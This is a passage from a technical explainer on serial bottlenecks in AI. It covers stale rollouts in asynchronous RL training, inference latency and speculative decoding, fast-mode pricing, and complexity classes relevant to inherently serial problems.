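Standard PPO, the algorithm that AReaL adapts, limits how far an update can move the model from the version that generated the rollout. When rollouts are old, this limit keeps the model close to an old and usually worse version. Fu and colleagues instead measure the limit from a recent version, and correct separately for the difference in token probabilities between that version and the one that generated the rollout. They tested both methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They measured lag in whole training steps, each of which contains several small updates.

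| Maximum lag | Score with standard PPO | Score with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

The correction made a lag of up to 8 nearly harmless, but larger lags still lowered the score. Each figure comes from a single run, which may be why standard PPO did worse with a lag of 4 than with 8. Khatri and colleagues, who used the PipelineRL method, found that maximum lags of 4 and 8 worked equally well. When Piché and colleagues trained conventionally, 32 updates per batch of rollouts made learning slower and unstable, and 64 made it diverge.

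Much larger lags may be possible. In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng (2025) reports that a modified algorithm matched training on fresh data even when the rollouts were at least 256 updates old, on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. But in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model fell for every algorithm tested, with or without the paper's correction, when the number of updates per batch of rollouts rose from 4 to 16.

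According to *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), old rollouts still contain useful information, and the failures come from updates on tokens in below-average rollouts that the current model has already become unlikely to produce. GRPO lowers the probability of these tokens further, along with that of the text after them, which the current model would rarely reach anyway.

The tolerable lag also depends on the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters without correcting for old data, and sent new parameters to the rollout workers once every S updates. Runs collapsed when S times the learning rate exceeded roughly 3 × 10⁻⁶, so doubling S halved the highest stable learning rate. Unstable runs could improve at first, then collapse after 32 to 320 updates, depending on the learning rate, so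 a short test can make an unstable setting look safe.

This could cancel the benefit of a larger lag. Doubling the lag lets twice as many updates happen during a rollout, but each can move the model only half as far. If progress depends on the total distance moved, training takes just as long. A larger lag would then save time only if something else limited the learning rate, or if a correction like those of Fu and Zheng moved the boundary.

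### Faster decoding and shorter tasks

Generating tokens faster shortens rollouts without making the data any older, but it doesn't speed up the tools. Suppose an eight-hour rollout consists of six hours of generation and two hours of running tests. Doubling the token speed cuts the rollout to five hours, and the minimum time for 500 synchronous updates falls from 167 days to 104.

Developers can also make the attempts shorter. Khatri and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens by inserting a sentence saying that time was up. When they raised the limit on total length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model improved more slowly at first, but its projected final performance was higher. So short attempts may speed up early training, but using them throughout could limit the model's final performance.

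Mixing short and long tasks could reduce this training time. With synchronous updates, 450 updates on ten-minute tasks followed by 50 on eight-hour tasks would take at least about 20 days. This would work only if the model can learn most of the skills needed for a long task, such as noticing an early mistake hours later, from short ones.

### Evolution strategies

*Evolution strategies* train a model without computing gradients. Each worker makes small random changes to all the parameters, tries some tasks with the changed model, and reports the average score. The update moves the parameters towards changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below. For example, if a parameter is 5.0, and a model with 5.1 scores 0.6 while one with 4.9 scores 0.4, the update increases the parameter.

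A worker generates its changes from a random seed, and any other computer can recreate them from that seed. The worker therefore only has to send the seed, the score and the version of the model it started from. These three numbers take about 24 bytes, while a gradient for a model with 4 billion parameters takes 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Slow connections between workers thus matter much less than in data-parallel training.

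Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in 2017 to train networks for video games and simulated robots on more than a thousand parallel workers. On Atari games, the method needed 3 to 10 times as much data as a gradient-based one, because each worker returns a single score for the combined effect of all its parameter changes, which gives little information about any one parameter.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the method to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters, though many researchers had believed this limitation would make it impractical for large models.

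Hoy, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO in *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find and buy products in a simulated online shop. Synchronous evolution strategies used 51,200 rollouts and solved 72.7% of 128 test tasks, while synchronous GRPO used 25,600 and solved 77.3%. Evolution strategies needed 0.4 times as much computation as GRPO in this run, because they avoid the backward pass, but up to 2.8 times as much in larger runs.

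A round of evolution strategies still takes as long as its rollouts, so the serial limit can only be reduced by tolerating lag. Allowing a lag of one update lowered the score to 71.9%, a difference of one task. In a harsher test, the researchers increased the lag in stages to 128 updates, with no fresh scores after the first round, and the final model solved 68.8% of the tasks. A count through that schedule shows that only about seven evaluations had to run one after another to produce 200 updates.

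That is promising for long rollouts, but the experiment used artificial delays and tested each setting once, on tasks of at most 15 turns. Training with evolution strategies also damaged the model's other abilities. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the synchronous version lowered accuracy from 80% to 76%, and a run that included some scores 128 updates old lowered it to 67%. GRPO kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the original model's.

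## How fast one model can answer

A language model reads much faster than it writes, because it can process all the tokens of a prompt together but has to finish each token of a reply before starting the next.

A single H100 GPU running Llama 3 70B, Meta's model with 70 billion parameters, would perform about two operations per parameter for each token. (In practice the model needs at least two H100s, because its parameters take up 140 GB at two bytes each and each GPU has 80 GB of memory.) A prompt of 1,000 tokens would therefore take 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 0.14 seconds at the chip's peak rate of about 10¹⁵ per second. Writing a reply of 1,000 tokens would take the same number of operations but 42 seconds.

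The difference comes from how often the GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from its main memory. It fetches all 140 GB for each token of the reply, which takes 42 milliseconds at 3.3 terabytes per second and leaves its arithmetic units mostly idle. It fetches them only once for all 1,000 tokens of the prompt.

### Batching lowers the cost, not the wait

Providers recover most of this wasted capacity by serving many users at once. The GPU fetches the parameters once and uses them to compute the next token of every reply in the batch. The table shows the effect for Llama 3 70B on the imaginary single H100, at a rental price of $2 per hour.

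| Requests in the batch | Time per token in each reply | Tokens per second, all replies | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | 24 | $23.60 |
| 30 | 42 ms | 710 | $0.79 |
| 300 | 42 ms | 7,100 | $0.08 |
| 600 | 84 ms | 7,100 | $0.08 |

In batches of up to about 300 requests, the GPU can do the arithmetic while it fetches the parameters, so another user adds almost nothing to the cost and doesn't slow anyone down. Past that point, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, and a larger batch slows every reply without making any cheaper. No batch size gives a user more than 24 tokens per second, because each pass through the model adds only one token to each reply.

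Ten tokens per second used to be considered fast enough, because people read at about that speed. According to Epoch AI's article *Inference Economics of Language Models*, that stopped being true once models began to reason at length and work in agentic loops. At that speed, a reply of 100,000 tokens would take almost three hours. To generate it faster, a provider has to divide the work on each token among several GPUs.

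### A formula for the time per token

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) derives how fast a model can answer when its parameters are split across GPUs. With N GPUs, each one holds 1/N of the parameters and all of them fetch their shares at the same time, so the fetching time for Llama 3 70B falls from 42.4 milliseconds to 42.4/N milliseconds.

The GPUs then combine their partial results with an all-reduce. When N is large, cutting each table of parameters along both its rows and its columns is most efficient, so that the GPUs form a square grid. Each all-reduce then involves only the √N GPUs along one side of the grid. An all-reduce on a ring of R chips takes 2(R − 1) messages in sequence (six for the ring of four chips in the training example), so each all-reduce here takes 2(√N − 1) messages, each with a delay of t_hop.

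A transformer layer has four matrix multiplications that must run in order. One prepares the inputs to attention, one processes its output, and two make up the *feedforward block*, which transforms each position separately. With one all-reduce after each,

time per token = layers × 4 × 2(√N − 1) × t_hop + (size of the parameters) / (N × memory bandwidth)

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each token needs 320 all-reduces. Erdil takes t_hop to be 1 microsecond, about the best that Nvidia's communication software can do. The formula becomes

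time per token = 0.64 ms × (√N − 1) + 42.4 ms / N

| GPUs | Communication | Fetching parameters | Total per token | Tokens per second in one reply | Cost per token (one GPU = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 | 2.6 |
| 52 | 4.0 ms | 0.8 ms | 4.8 ms | 209 | 5.9 |
| 208 | 8.6 ms | 0.2 ms | 8.8 ms | 114 | 43 |

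The reply is fastest on 26 GPUs. Doubling the hardware to 52 GPUs makes it 11% slower and more than doubles the cost of each token. In Brent's bound, surplus processors didn't slow the computation because its depth stayed the same. Here, every extra GPU adds messages to the chain of steps that must finish before each token is produced.

To find the best number for any model, set the derivative of the formula to zero. For Llama 3 70B this gives N^(3/2) = 42.4/0.32, or N = 26. Substituting the result back into the formula gives the shortest possible time per token, which for large models is approximately

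3 × (layers × 4 × t_hop)^(2/3) × (fetching time on one GPU)^(1/3)

Communication delay has the larger exponent, so reducing it helps more. Halving t_hop makes replies 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, times faster, while doubling the memory bandwidth makes them only 2^(1/3), or 1.26, times faster. The exact formula, which includes a small term the approximation drops, gives gains of 1.54 and 1.31, which would bring Llama 3 70B to about 362 and 308 tokens per second. The best number of GPUs also changes, to 41 with the shorter delay but only 16 with the faster memory, because each GPU then gets through its share sooner.

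### What the simple formula leaves out

Real systems are slower than this. Starting an all-reduce takes time even if the message is tiny, and so does starting a matrix multiplication. In Erdil's full model, each all-reduce has a fixed delay of 6.8 microseconds and each matrix multiplication has one of 4 microseconds. With 320 of each per token, these delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds, which would keep Llama 3 70B below 290 tokens per second even if messages between GPUs arrived instantly and fetching took no time. An all-reduce across multiple servers takes longer, by about 10 microseconds for each doubling of the number of servers.

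The links between GPUs also have limited bandwidth, and the amount of data they carry grows with the batch. For a model that represents each token by 10,000 numbers, a batch of 100 requests adds about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce within a server. Over 320 all-reduces, this adds about 5 milliseconds, which is more than the total time per token on 26 GPUs in the table.

This is why faster replies cost so much more in practice than the simple formula suggests. In the formula, the fastest setup costs at most about three times as much per token as the cheapest one (2.6 times for Llama 3 70B), but only because about 300 requests share every fetch. If large batches congest the links, a provider who wants faster replies has to process fewer requests at a time, so each user pays for a larger share of the hardware.

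Erdil's results for Llama 3 70B, with parameters stored in one byte each and a technique called speculative decoding, illustrate the range of speeds and prices. One efficient setup uses 7 GPUs to serve 136 requests at 107 tokens per second each, for $0.27 per million tokens. The fastest setup uses 24 GPUs to serve a single request at 189 tokens per second. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $70 per million tokens. A batch of five or ten requests would presumably be nearly as fast and much cheaper per token, so $70 exaggerates the price of high speed, but the last few tokens per second are clearly very expensive.

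Network latency therefore sets the top speed, while bandwidth has more effect on how many users can share it. Without latency there would be no top speed, because adding GPUs would keep reducing the work each one had to do. Epoch AI explains that a provider could then keep quadrupling the speed by doubling the cost per token. Each time, eight times as many GPUs would run at half the utilization and finish each token in a quarter of the time.

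#### Long contexts

To generate a token, the model also needs certain intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. The system stores them in a *KV cache* (for keys and values, the numbers that attention uses) and has to fetch the whole cache for each new token. Every conversation has its own cache, so the conversations in a batch can't share one fetch of it, as they do with the parameters.

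For Mistral Large 2, a French model with 123 billion parameters, the cache takes about 360 kilobytes per token, or 36 GB after 100,000 tokens. The parameters take 244 GB, so with a batch of seven or more such conversations, the GPUs spend more time fetching caches than parameters. The cache adds about $6 per million tokens of output in most situations, however large the batch. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, stores a compressed cache of about 60 kilobytes per token. Fetching it takes a sixth of the time, but attention then needs several times as much arithmetic.

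#### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its sub-networks, or experts, for each token, so a single request has to fetch only a small part of the parameters. Other requests in the batch will need other experts, though. If each token uses one expert in eight, chosen at random, a batch of one fetches 12.5% of the experts' parameters, a batch of eight fetches about 66%, and a batch of 32 fetches nearly 99%. Practical batch sizes therefore lose most of the saving in memory traffic but keep the saving in arithmetic.

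Mixture-of-experts models have an advantage in communication, because GPUs that hold whole experts exchange much less data than GPUs that hold slices of every matrix. In the full model, DeepSeek-V3 reaches at most 215 tokens per second, compared with 189 for Llama 3 70B.

### Comparison with real providers

Erdil compared the predictions with speeds that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, reported in 2024. On Nvidia hardware, the fastest providers reached about 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and about 150 for Llama 3 70B. The simple formula gives limits of 966 and 234. Providers had no obvious reason to run at the limit, where costs rise steeply, so these figures are consistent with the formula but are only a weak test of it.

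A better test is how speed changes with model size. The number of layers in a model grows roughly with the fourth root of its number of parameters, so the formula gives a time per token that grows with the square root of that number. If Llama 3 8B runs at 400 tokens per second, a 70-billion-parameter model should reach about 135 and a 405-billion-parameter one about 56. Erdil finds both figures consistent with the speeds of the best providers. Google's PaLM models fit even more closely. On Google's own chips, the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Starting from 4 milliseconds, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 for the two larger models.

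Erdil warns against giving this too much weight, because the simple formula ignores several things that should make large models slower than it predicts. These seem to roughly cancel out, but may not on other hardware or for other designs.

The full model at first failed to match one observation, the combination of speed and price at which the leading provider offered Llama 3 70B. According to the model, that combination was impossible even with the parameters compressed to one byte each. Erdil concluded that the provider was using speculative decoding or something like it, and the model fits under that assumption. This is plausible, but Erdil acknowledges that the provider's software for exchanging data might also have been better than Nvidia's.

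The full model also suggests that new hardware raises serial speed slowly. The maximum speed for a single reply from Llama 3 70B rises from 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100 to 132 on the A100 that followed it and 152 on the H100, a gain of only 45% over two GPU generations.

### Speculative decoding

Checking a text is quicker than writing it, because all its tokens are already known and can be processed in parallel. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass. If the draft is good, that pass yields several tokens instead of one.

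The check is designed to give the result exactly the same probabilities as text from the large model alone. Suppose the next word can only be "cat" or "dog". The small model gives each a probability of 50%, while the large model gives "cat" 40% and "dog" 60%.

- If the draft has "cat", the system accepts it with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80%, because the small model suggests it too often.
- If the draft has "dog", the system always accepts it.
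- If the system rejects "cat", it replaces it with a word that the small model suggests too rarely. Here that can only be "dog".

"Cat" therefore appears in 50% × 80% = 40% of cases and "dog" in the remaining 60%, matching the large model's probabilities. After a rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft, because it continued from the rejected word, and starts a new one.

How much time this saves depends on how often the system accepts a token. Say the probability is α for each token, independently of the others, and the draft has γ tokens. The first token is always settled, since the system either accepts it or replaces it. The second counts only if the first was accepted, the third only if the first two were, and so on. The average number of tokens gained per pass of the large model is therefore

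1 + α + α² + … + α^(γ−1) = (1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and a draft of four tokens, this gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 2.95 tokens per round. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds for the large model and 1 millisecond for the small one, a round takes 14 milliseconds. That is 4.7 milliseconds per token instead of 10, so the reply is 2.1 times faster. The table gives the speedup for other cases.

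| Tokens in the draft | 70% accepted | 80% accepted | 90% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

Longer drafts soon stop helping, because the small model has to write them one token at a time and the large model usually discards the end of a long draft. Even with an infinitely fast small model, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − α), where α is the acceptance rate. At an acceptance rate of 80%, that limit is 5. Erdil measured acceptance rates between 70% and 90% for pairs of Llama models.

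With Llama 3 8B writing the drafts at an 80% acceptance rate, the full model's recommended setup for Llama 3 70B speeds up from 69 to 95 tokens per second at about the same cost. That is a 38% gain, while Erdil's text gives 66% at a fixed cost. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the speed doubles from 35 to 71 tokens per second, at a 12% higher cost. The larger model gains more because a pass of Llama 3 8B is shorter relative to one of its own passes.

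Speculative decoding does extra work to reduce the number of sequential passes, as the parallel scan does for linear recurrences. The draft model and the main model both have to process every token, including the ones the system discards. This extra work adds little time as long as the GPUs would otherwise be waiting for memory or messages, as they usually are when replies are fast. A provider that runs very large batches to save money has little spare computing capacity, so it gains less.

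### Writing several tokens at once

Some models write several tokens per pass without a separate draft. A *diffusion language model* starts with a reply that is all blanks and fills in many of them each round, based on the whole text so far. If it completes 1,024 tokens in 64 rounds, it needs a sixteenth as many sequential passes as a model that writes one token at a time.

The saving in time is smaller, since every round may have to process all 1,024 positions. On the imaginary single H100 from the beginning of this section, a 70-billion-parameter model would take 143 milliseconds per round and 9 seconds for the whole reply, compared with 43 seconds for ordinary generation. The reply would arrive 4.7 times sooner, not 16 times, and would need 64 times as much arithmetic. For a single user on an otherwise idle GPU, much of that arithmetic would use capacity that would otherwise go unused.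 For a provider with hundreds of simultaneous users, it would multiply the cost. Working through the reply in shorter blocks reduces the extra arithmetic but adds rounds.

Tokens chosen in the same round can also be inconsistent, because the model chooses each one independently of the others. Suppose a message should end with either "thank you" or "many thanks", each with a probability of 50%. If the model picks both words in the same round, each according to its own probabilities, half of the results are "thank thanks" or "many you". Using more rounds avoids such errors but takes longer. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* draws the random numbers in advance, so the model can compute which first word they imply and choose the second to match. For some problems, though, the theory of inherently serial problems suggests that a single pass probably can't do all the necessary computation,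 however the model is trained.

### Fewer layers and smaller numbers

In the formula for the time per token, the number of layers appears only in the communication term, where it multiplies the delay of each message. Halving the number of layers and widening them to keep 70 billion parameters therefore makes the model about 1.5 times as fast, the same as halving the delay. As with training, nobody knows exactly how much quality a shallower model loses.

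Google's PaLM models used a milder change. In an ordinary layer, the feedforward block takes the output of attention as its input, so it has to run second. In PaLM, both take the same input and run in parallel, which can cut the number of sequential matrix multiplications from four to two. Erdil considers this a minor gain in training but a significant one in inference, where each pass has to be much faster.

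Storing the parameters with less precision reduces the time to fetch them. By the cube-root rule, halving the number of bits should make the fastest replies 26% faster, and the full model gives roughly similar gains. Its recommended setup for Llama 3 70B generates 83 tokens per second with 16-bit parameters, 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit. The cost also falls, from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens, although very low precision can reduce the quality of the replies.

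### Chips that keep the parameters close

A GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips next to the processor. Groq and Cerebras make processors that hold a model's parameters in *on-chip memory*, which is much faster but takes up a lot of space on the chip. Groq's on-chip memory has a bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times that of an H100, but holds only about 230 megabytes, so storing the 140 GB of Llama 3 70B would take more than 600 chips.

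Groq connects its chips in a long pipeline, where each chip holds a small part of the model and passes its output to the next. Each token still has to go through all the chips in order, so the pipeline doesn't remove any steps from the chain. But each chip needs only about 3 microseconds to read its part, so reading the entire model takes less than 2 milliseconds per token, plus the time to pass results along.

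By the cube-root rule, 24 times the memory bandwidth should make replies 2.9 times faster. Erdil points out that in the 2024 data, Groq was generally two to three times as fast as the best provider on Nvidia hardware. This supports the idea that memory bandwidth has limited value while communication delays remain.

Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, so data that would travel over cables between GPUs can stay on the wafer. That should reduce both terms in the formula. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller model for programming that runs on this hardware. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* gives its speed as over 1,000 tokens per second, and Cerebras' *Why the AI Race Shifted to Speed* (2026) claims over 1,200.

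A much more capable model followed in August. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol produces up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware and runs up to 14 times faster than the standard service. These are the seller's best-case figures. They imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second, which a provider normally sets with cost in mind. OpenAI also sells a "Fast mode" of GPT-5.6 Sol that it says is up to 2.5 times faster than standard, so the Cerebras service is closer to 5.6 times faster than this mode. Outsiders don't know the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, so they can't compare these figures with Erdil's formula.

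The small memory may restrict which models can run this way. In *The Sol Also Rises*, the commentator mtslive speculates that OpenAI designed GPT-5.6 Sol around the limits of Cerebras chips and gave up some capability to do so. The evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI signed its agreement with Cerebras in January 2026, reportedly two months before it finished pretraining the model, and the earlier GPT-5.5 wasn't available on Cerebras hardware.

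### What speed sells for

On 7 February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model at the time, and promised 2.5 times the speed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated in *Claude*, a blog post from the same day, that it cost six times the normal price: $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, instead of $5 and $25. A discount halved the fast mode's price until 16 February.

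The premium later fell to twice the standard price. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for fast mode on Claude Opus 4.8 and left the standard price at $5 and $25, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. By late 2026 it was also charging twice the standard price for fast mode on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol has the same terms, with up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode* documentation.

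| Service | Speed the company advertises | Price relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode (February 2026) | 2.5 times standard | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | 2.5 times | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to 2.5 times | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | up to 2.5 times | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast (until 28 February 2027) | – | 3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast (from 1 March 2027) | – | 6 |

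The last two prices come from OpenAI's rate card, which doesn't list a speed for this model. OpenAI takes 30% off the standard price for background requests if it has up to two hours to complete them, and 40% off if it has up to eight.

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second at standard speed, close to the 52.8 that *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a review of Claude Opus 5, gives for that model. A chain of reasoning with 100,000 tokens then takes 33 minutes and costs $2.50 at $25 per million tokens. At 2.5 times the speed, it takes 13 minutes. At the launch price for Opus 4.6, the faster run would cost $15, so the buyer would pay an extra $12.50 to save 20 minutes, or $37.50 per hour saved. At the price for Opus 4.8, each hour saved would cost $7.50.

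These figures are prices, and none of the companies publishes what a fast token costs to produce. Costs alone don't easily explain how the prices have changed. Anthropic cut the price of its fast mode from six times the standard rate to twice that rate, while the advertised speedup stayed the same. Better software or hardware could explain part of the cut, but Anthropic may also have set a high price at first because it had little capacity. OpenAI announced months in advance that its Ultrafast price would double on 1 March, and the service presumably won't become twice as expensive to run that day.

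Cerebras, which sells fast chips, took the sixfold price of Anthropic's fast mode as evidence that speed could be worth more than intelligence. It pointed out that Opus 4.6 cost only 66% more than Anthropic's mid-range model, Sonnet 4.6. This was weak evidence, because a list price doesn't show how many people pay it. The price of fast mode has also since fallen to twice the standard price. Erdil's analysis of the 2024 market gives some support to the idea that buyers value speed highly. To match the speeds at which providers then chose to run, he had to assume that the value of a token rises with about the cube of the speed. By that rule, a token delivered 2.5 times faster would be worth almost 16 times as much. But he chose the exponent to fit the data and used the same one for all customers.

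Fast mode shortens only the serial part of a request, which is generating the output tokens. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation says the gain is mainly in output tokens per second, not in the time to the first token, much of which can go into reading the prompt. Anthropic recommends fast mode for interactive work such as live debugging, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. Fast mode would save the most time on those long tasks because they generate the most tokens in sequence, but often nobody is waiting for the result.

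## Problems believed to need many steps in sequence

Paying for faster tokens makes sense only if more chips can't produce the same answer through a shorter chain of steps. More chips can shorten the chain for a running total, for example, because the additions can be rearranged in pairs and done at the same time. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, classifies problems by whether such a rearrangement exists, and most theorists believe that some problems have none.

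### Complexity classes

The class *P* contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a *polynomial* number of steps, meaning at most a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. To study how well these problems parallelize, theorists describe the computation as a *circuit*, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. The circuit's size is its number of gates, which corresponds to an algorithm's work. Its depth is the length of the longest path through it, which corresponds to the algorithm's depth.

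*NC* is the class of problems that circuits can solve with polynomial size and *polylogarithmic* depth, meaning at most a fixed power of log n, where n is the input length. *TC* is defined the same way but also allows *majority gates*, which take any number of bits and output 1 if more than half of them are 1. Ordinary gates can compute a majority in logarithmic depth, so NC and TC contain the same problems. Majority gates matter more in *TC⁰*, where depth must stay constant as the input grows.

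| Class | Circuit size | Circuit depth | A problem in the class, probably not in the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | polynomial | constant | Adding a list of numbers |
| NC, or TC | polynomial | polylogarithmic | Finding out whether two points in a network are connected |
| P | polynomial | polynomial | Working out the output of any given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. No one has proved that any two of them differ.

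### Adding numbers and running Rule 110

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding a list of whole numbers is in TC⁰. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log n rounds, but majority gates can count many bits at once, so a circuit of constant depth can compute the sum.

Suppose we want to know whether 1,000 bits contain an odd number of ones. On the first level, gates test in parallel whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to 1,000. A majority gate can make each of these tests if we add some constant inputs. The second level finds the number k for which "at least k" is true and "at least k + 1" is false. The third level checks whether k is odd. A million bits need more gates but still only three levels. Adding a list of whole numbers takes a few more levels because of the carries, but the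 number of levels still doesn't depend on the length of the list. These counts treat a gate with a million inputs as one step, while a chip with two-input gates would need at least 20 levels to combine that many inputs.

*Rule 110* is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and all change together in rounds. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1, in which case it becomes 0. A single 1 in a row of zeros develops like this:

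```
     1
    11
   111
  1101
 11111
110001
```

The value of one cell after N rounds depends on three cells in the round before, five in the round before that, and so on. Computing it takes N² updates in N successive rounds. For 1,000 rounds, that is a million updates with a depth of 1,000, the same work and depth as in the example for Brent's bound.

A lookup table can skip some rounds. A cell's value two rounds later depends on five cells, so a table with 2⁵ = 32 entries can skip two rounds at once. Skipping ten rounds at once takes a table with 2²¹ entries (about two million) and reduces the depth to about 100. Skipping all 1,000 rounds would take 2²⁰⁰¹ entries.

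Liu and colleagues argue that Rule 110 has no efficient general shortcut. A row of cells can encode any computer program and its data, so a shortcut for Rule 110 would be a shortcut for every program. The argument also requires that encoding a program doesn't slow it down too much, which Neary and Woods proved in 2006.

### P-complete problems

A problem in P is *P-complete* if every other problem in P can be translated into it with very little computation. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a given circuit on given inputs. Any program that runs in polynomial time can be written as a circuit of polynomial size, so a shallow method for evaluating circuits would also give a shallow version of every such program. Another P-complete problem is deciding whether a set of if-then rules contradicts itself.

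If anyone found a method with polylogarithmic depth for a single P-complete problem, all of P would be in NC. Many P-complete problems are known, and no one has found such a method for any of them. This is a good reason to believe that P is larger than NC, but not a proof.

Liu and colleagues call a problem *inherently serial* if it is outside TC, but such a problem can still allow large speedups. Suppose a problem takes n steps in sequence and the fastest possible parallel method takes √n. The problem is inherently serial, yet for n = 1,000,000 the parallel method takes 1,000 steps instead of a million. A method that takes (log₂ n)³ steps would count as parallel but would need about 8,000 steps at that size. The classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they are an uncertain guide for any particular size.

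### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

The Serial Scaling Hypothesis of Liu and colleagues holds that for many important problems in machine learning, adding parallel computation isn't enough and progress requires more computation in sequence. The argument has four parts, which differ in how well they are established:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Some problems in P have no circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth | Unproven assumption, widely believed |
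| Simulation, sequential decisions and mathematical reasoning include such problems | Conjecture, with theorems for some cases |
| A model with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass | Theorem about idealized models |
| Making such a model wider doesn't let it solve the serial problems, unless the width grows faster than any polynomial | Follows from the assumption and the theorem |

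Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if the first claim is false, the formal distinction between parallel and serial problems disappears. The second claim is more open to dispute because it connects the theory to tasks people care about.

For physical simulation, Liu and colleagues cite a 1982 result by Fredkin and Toffoli, who showed that billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can carry out any computation. Predicting where the balls will be is therefore as hard to parallelize as running an arbitrary program. But this is the worst case, and few real systems are arranged to act as computers. We can predict the pressure of a gas, for example, without following its molecules.

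Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about an artificial game of sequential decisions. The player sees a circuit of AND and OR gates, the circuit's inputs, and a separate chain of gates that all output 1. The player commits to either the circuit or the chain and selects gates from it. The reward is the depth of the deepest selected gate, or zero if any selected gate outputs 0. To play well, the player must judge whether the circuit's deepest gate with output 1 is deeper than the chain.

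We can estimate the gate's depth by offering a good player the same circuit against chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A circuit with 1,000 gates needs 11 games, which can all be played at once. But Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that estimating this depth is P-complete, even to within a constant factor. So if the first claim holds, no player with polylogarithmic depth can do even approximately well in every such game.

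This theorem shows that approximate answers in this game are just as hard to parallelize as exact ones. That addresses an obvious objection to the hypothesis, which is that approximate answers are often good enough. But the game was built for the proof, and Liu and colleagues accept that parallel methods may give acceptable approximations in practice, or solve most of the cases that come up.

### The parallelism tradeoff

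The third claim comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), which proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass, provided its numbers have at most about log n bits. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can carry out everything a layer does, including its sums over all positions. An 80-layer model needs 80 times the depth of one layer, but that depth is still constant because the number of layers doesn't grow with the input.

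Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that any architecture as parallelizable as the transformer will have similar limits, an idea they call the *parallelism tradeoff*. Part of this is true almost by definition. If a constant-depth circuit can run the whole model, the model can't compute anything that such circuits can't. The speculative part is that every model trained at massive scale will need to be this parallel. They also suggest that the limit could be beneficial if it steers learning towards useful solutions, though they have no evidence for this.

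Recurrent networks fit the tradeoff. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that linear RNNs, which a parallel scan can evaluate, can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. Nonlinear RNNs can solve P-complete problems if their numbers have enough digits. In an experiment on graph connectivity, only the nonlinear RNNs did well. These results don't contradict the methods for training nonlinear RNNs in parallel, because those methods are fast only when the RNN is predictable.

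The theorem covers only exact solutions and applies only when the input is long enough. A real model has a maximum input length, so in principle its parameters could contain a solution for every length it can receive. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) call unlimited input length a "useful abstraction" and note that real context windows are large but fixed.

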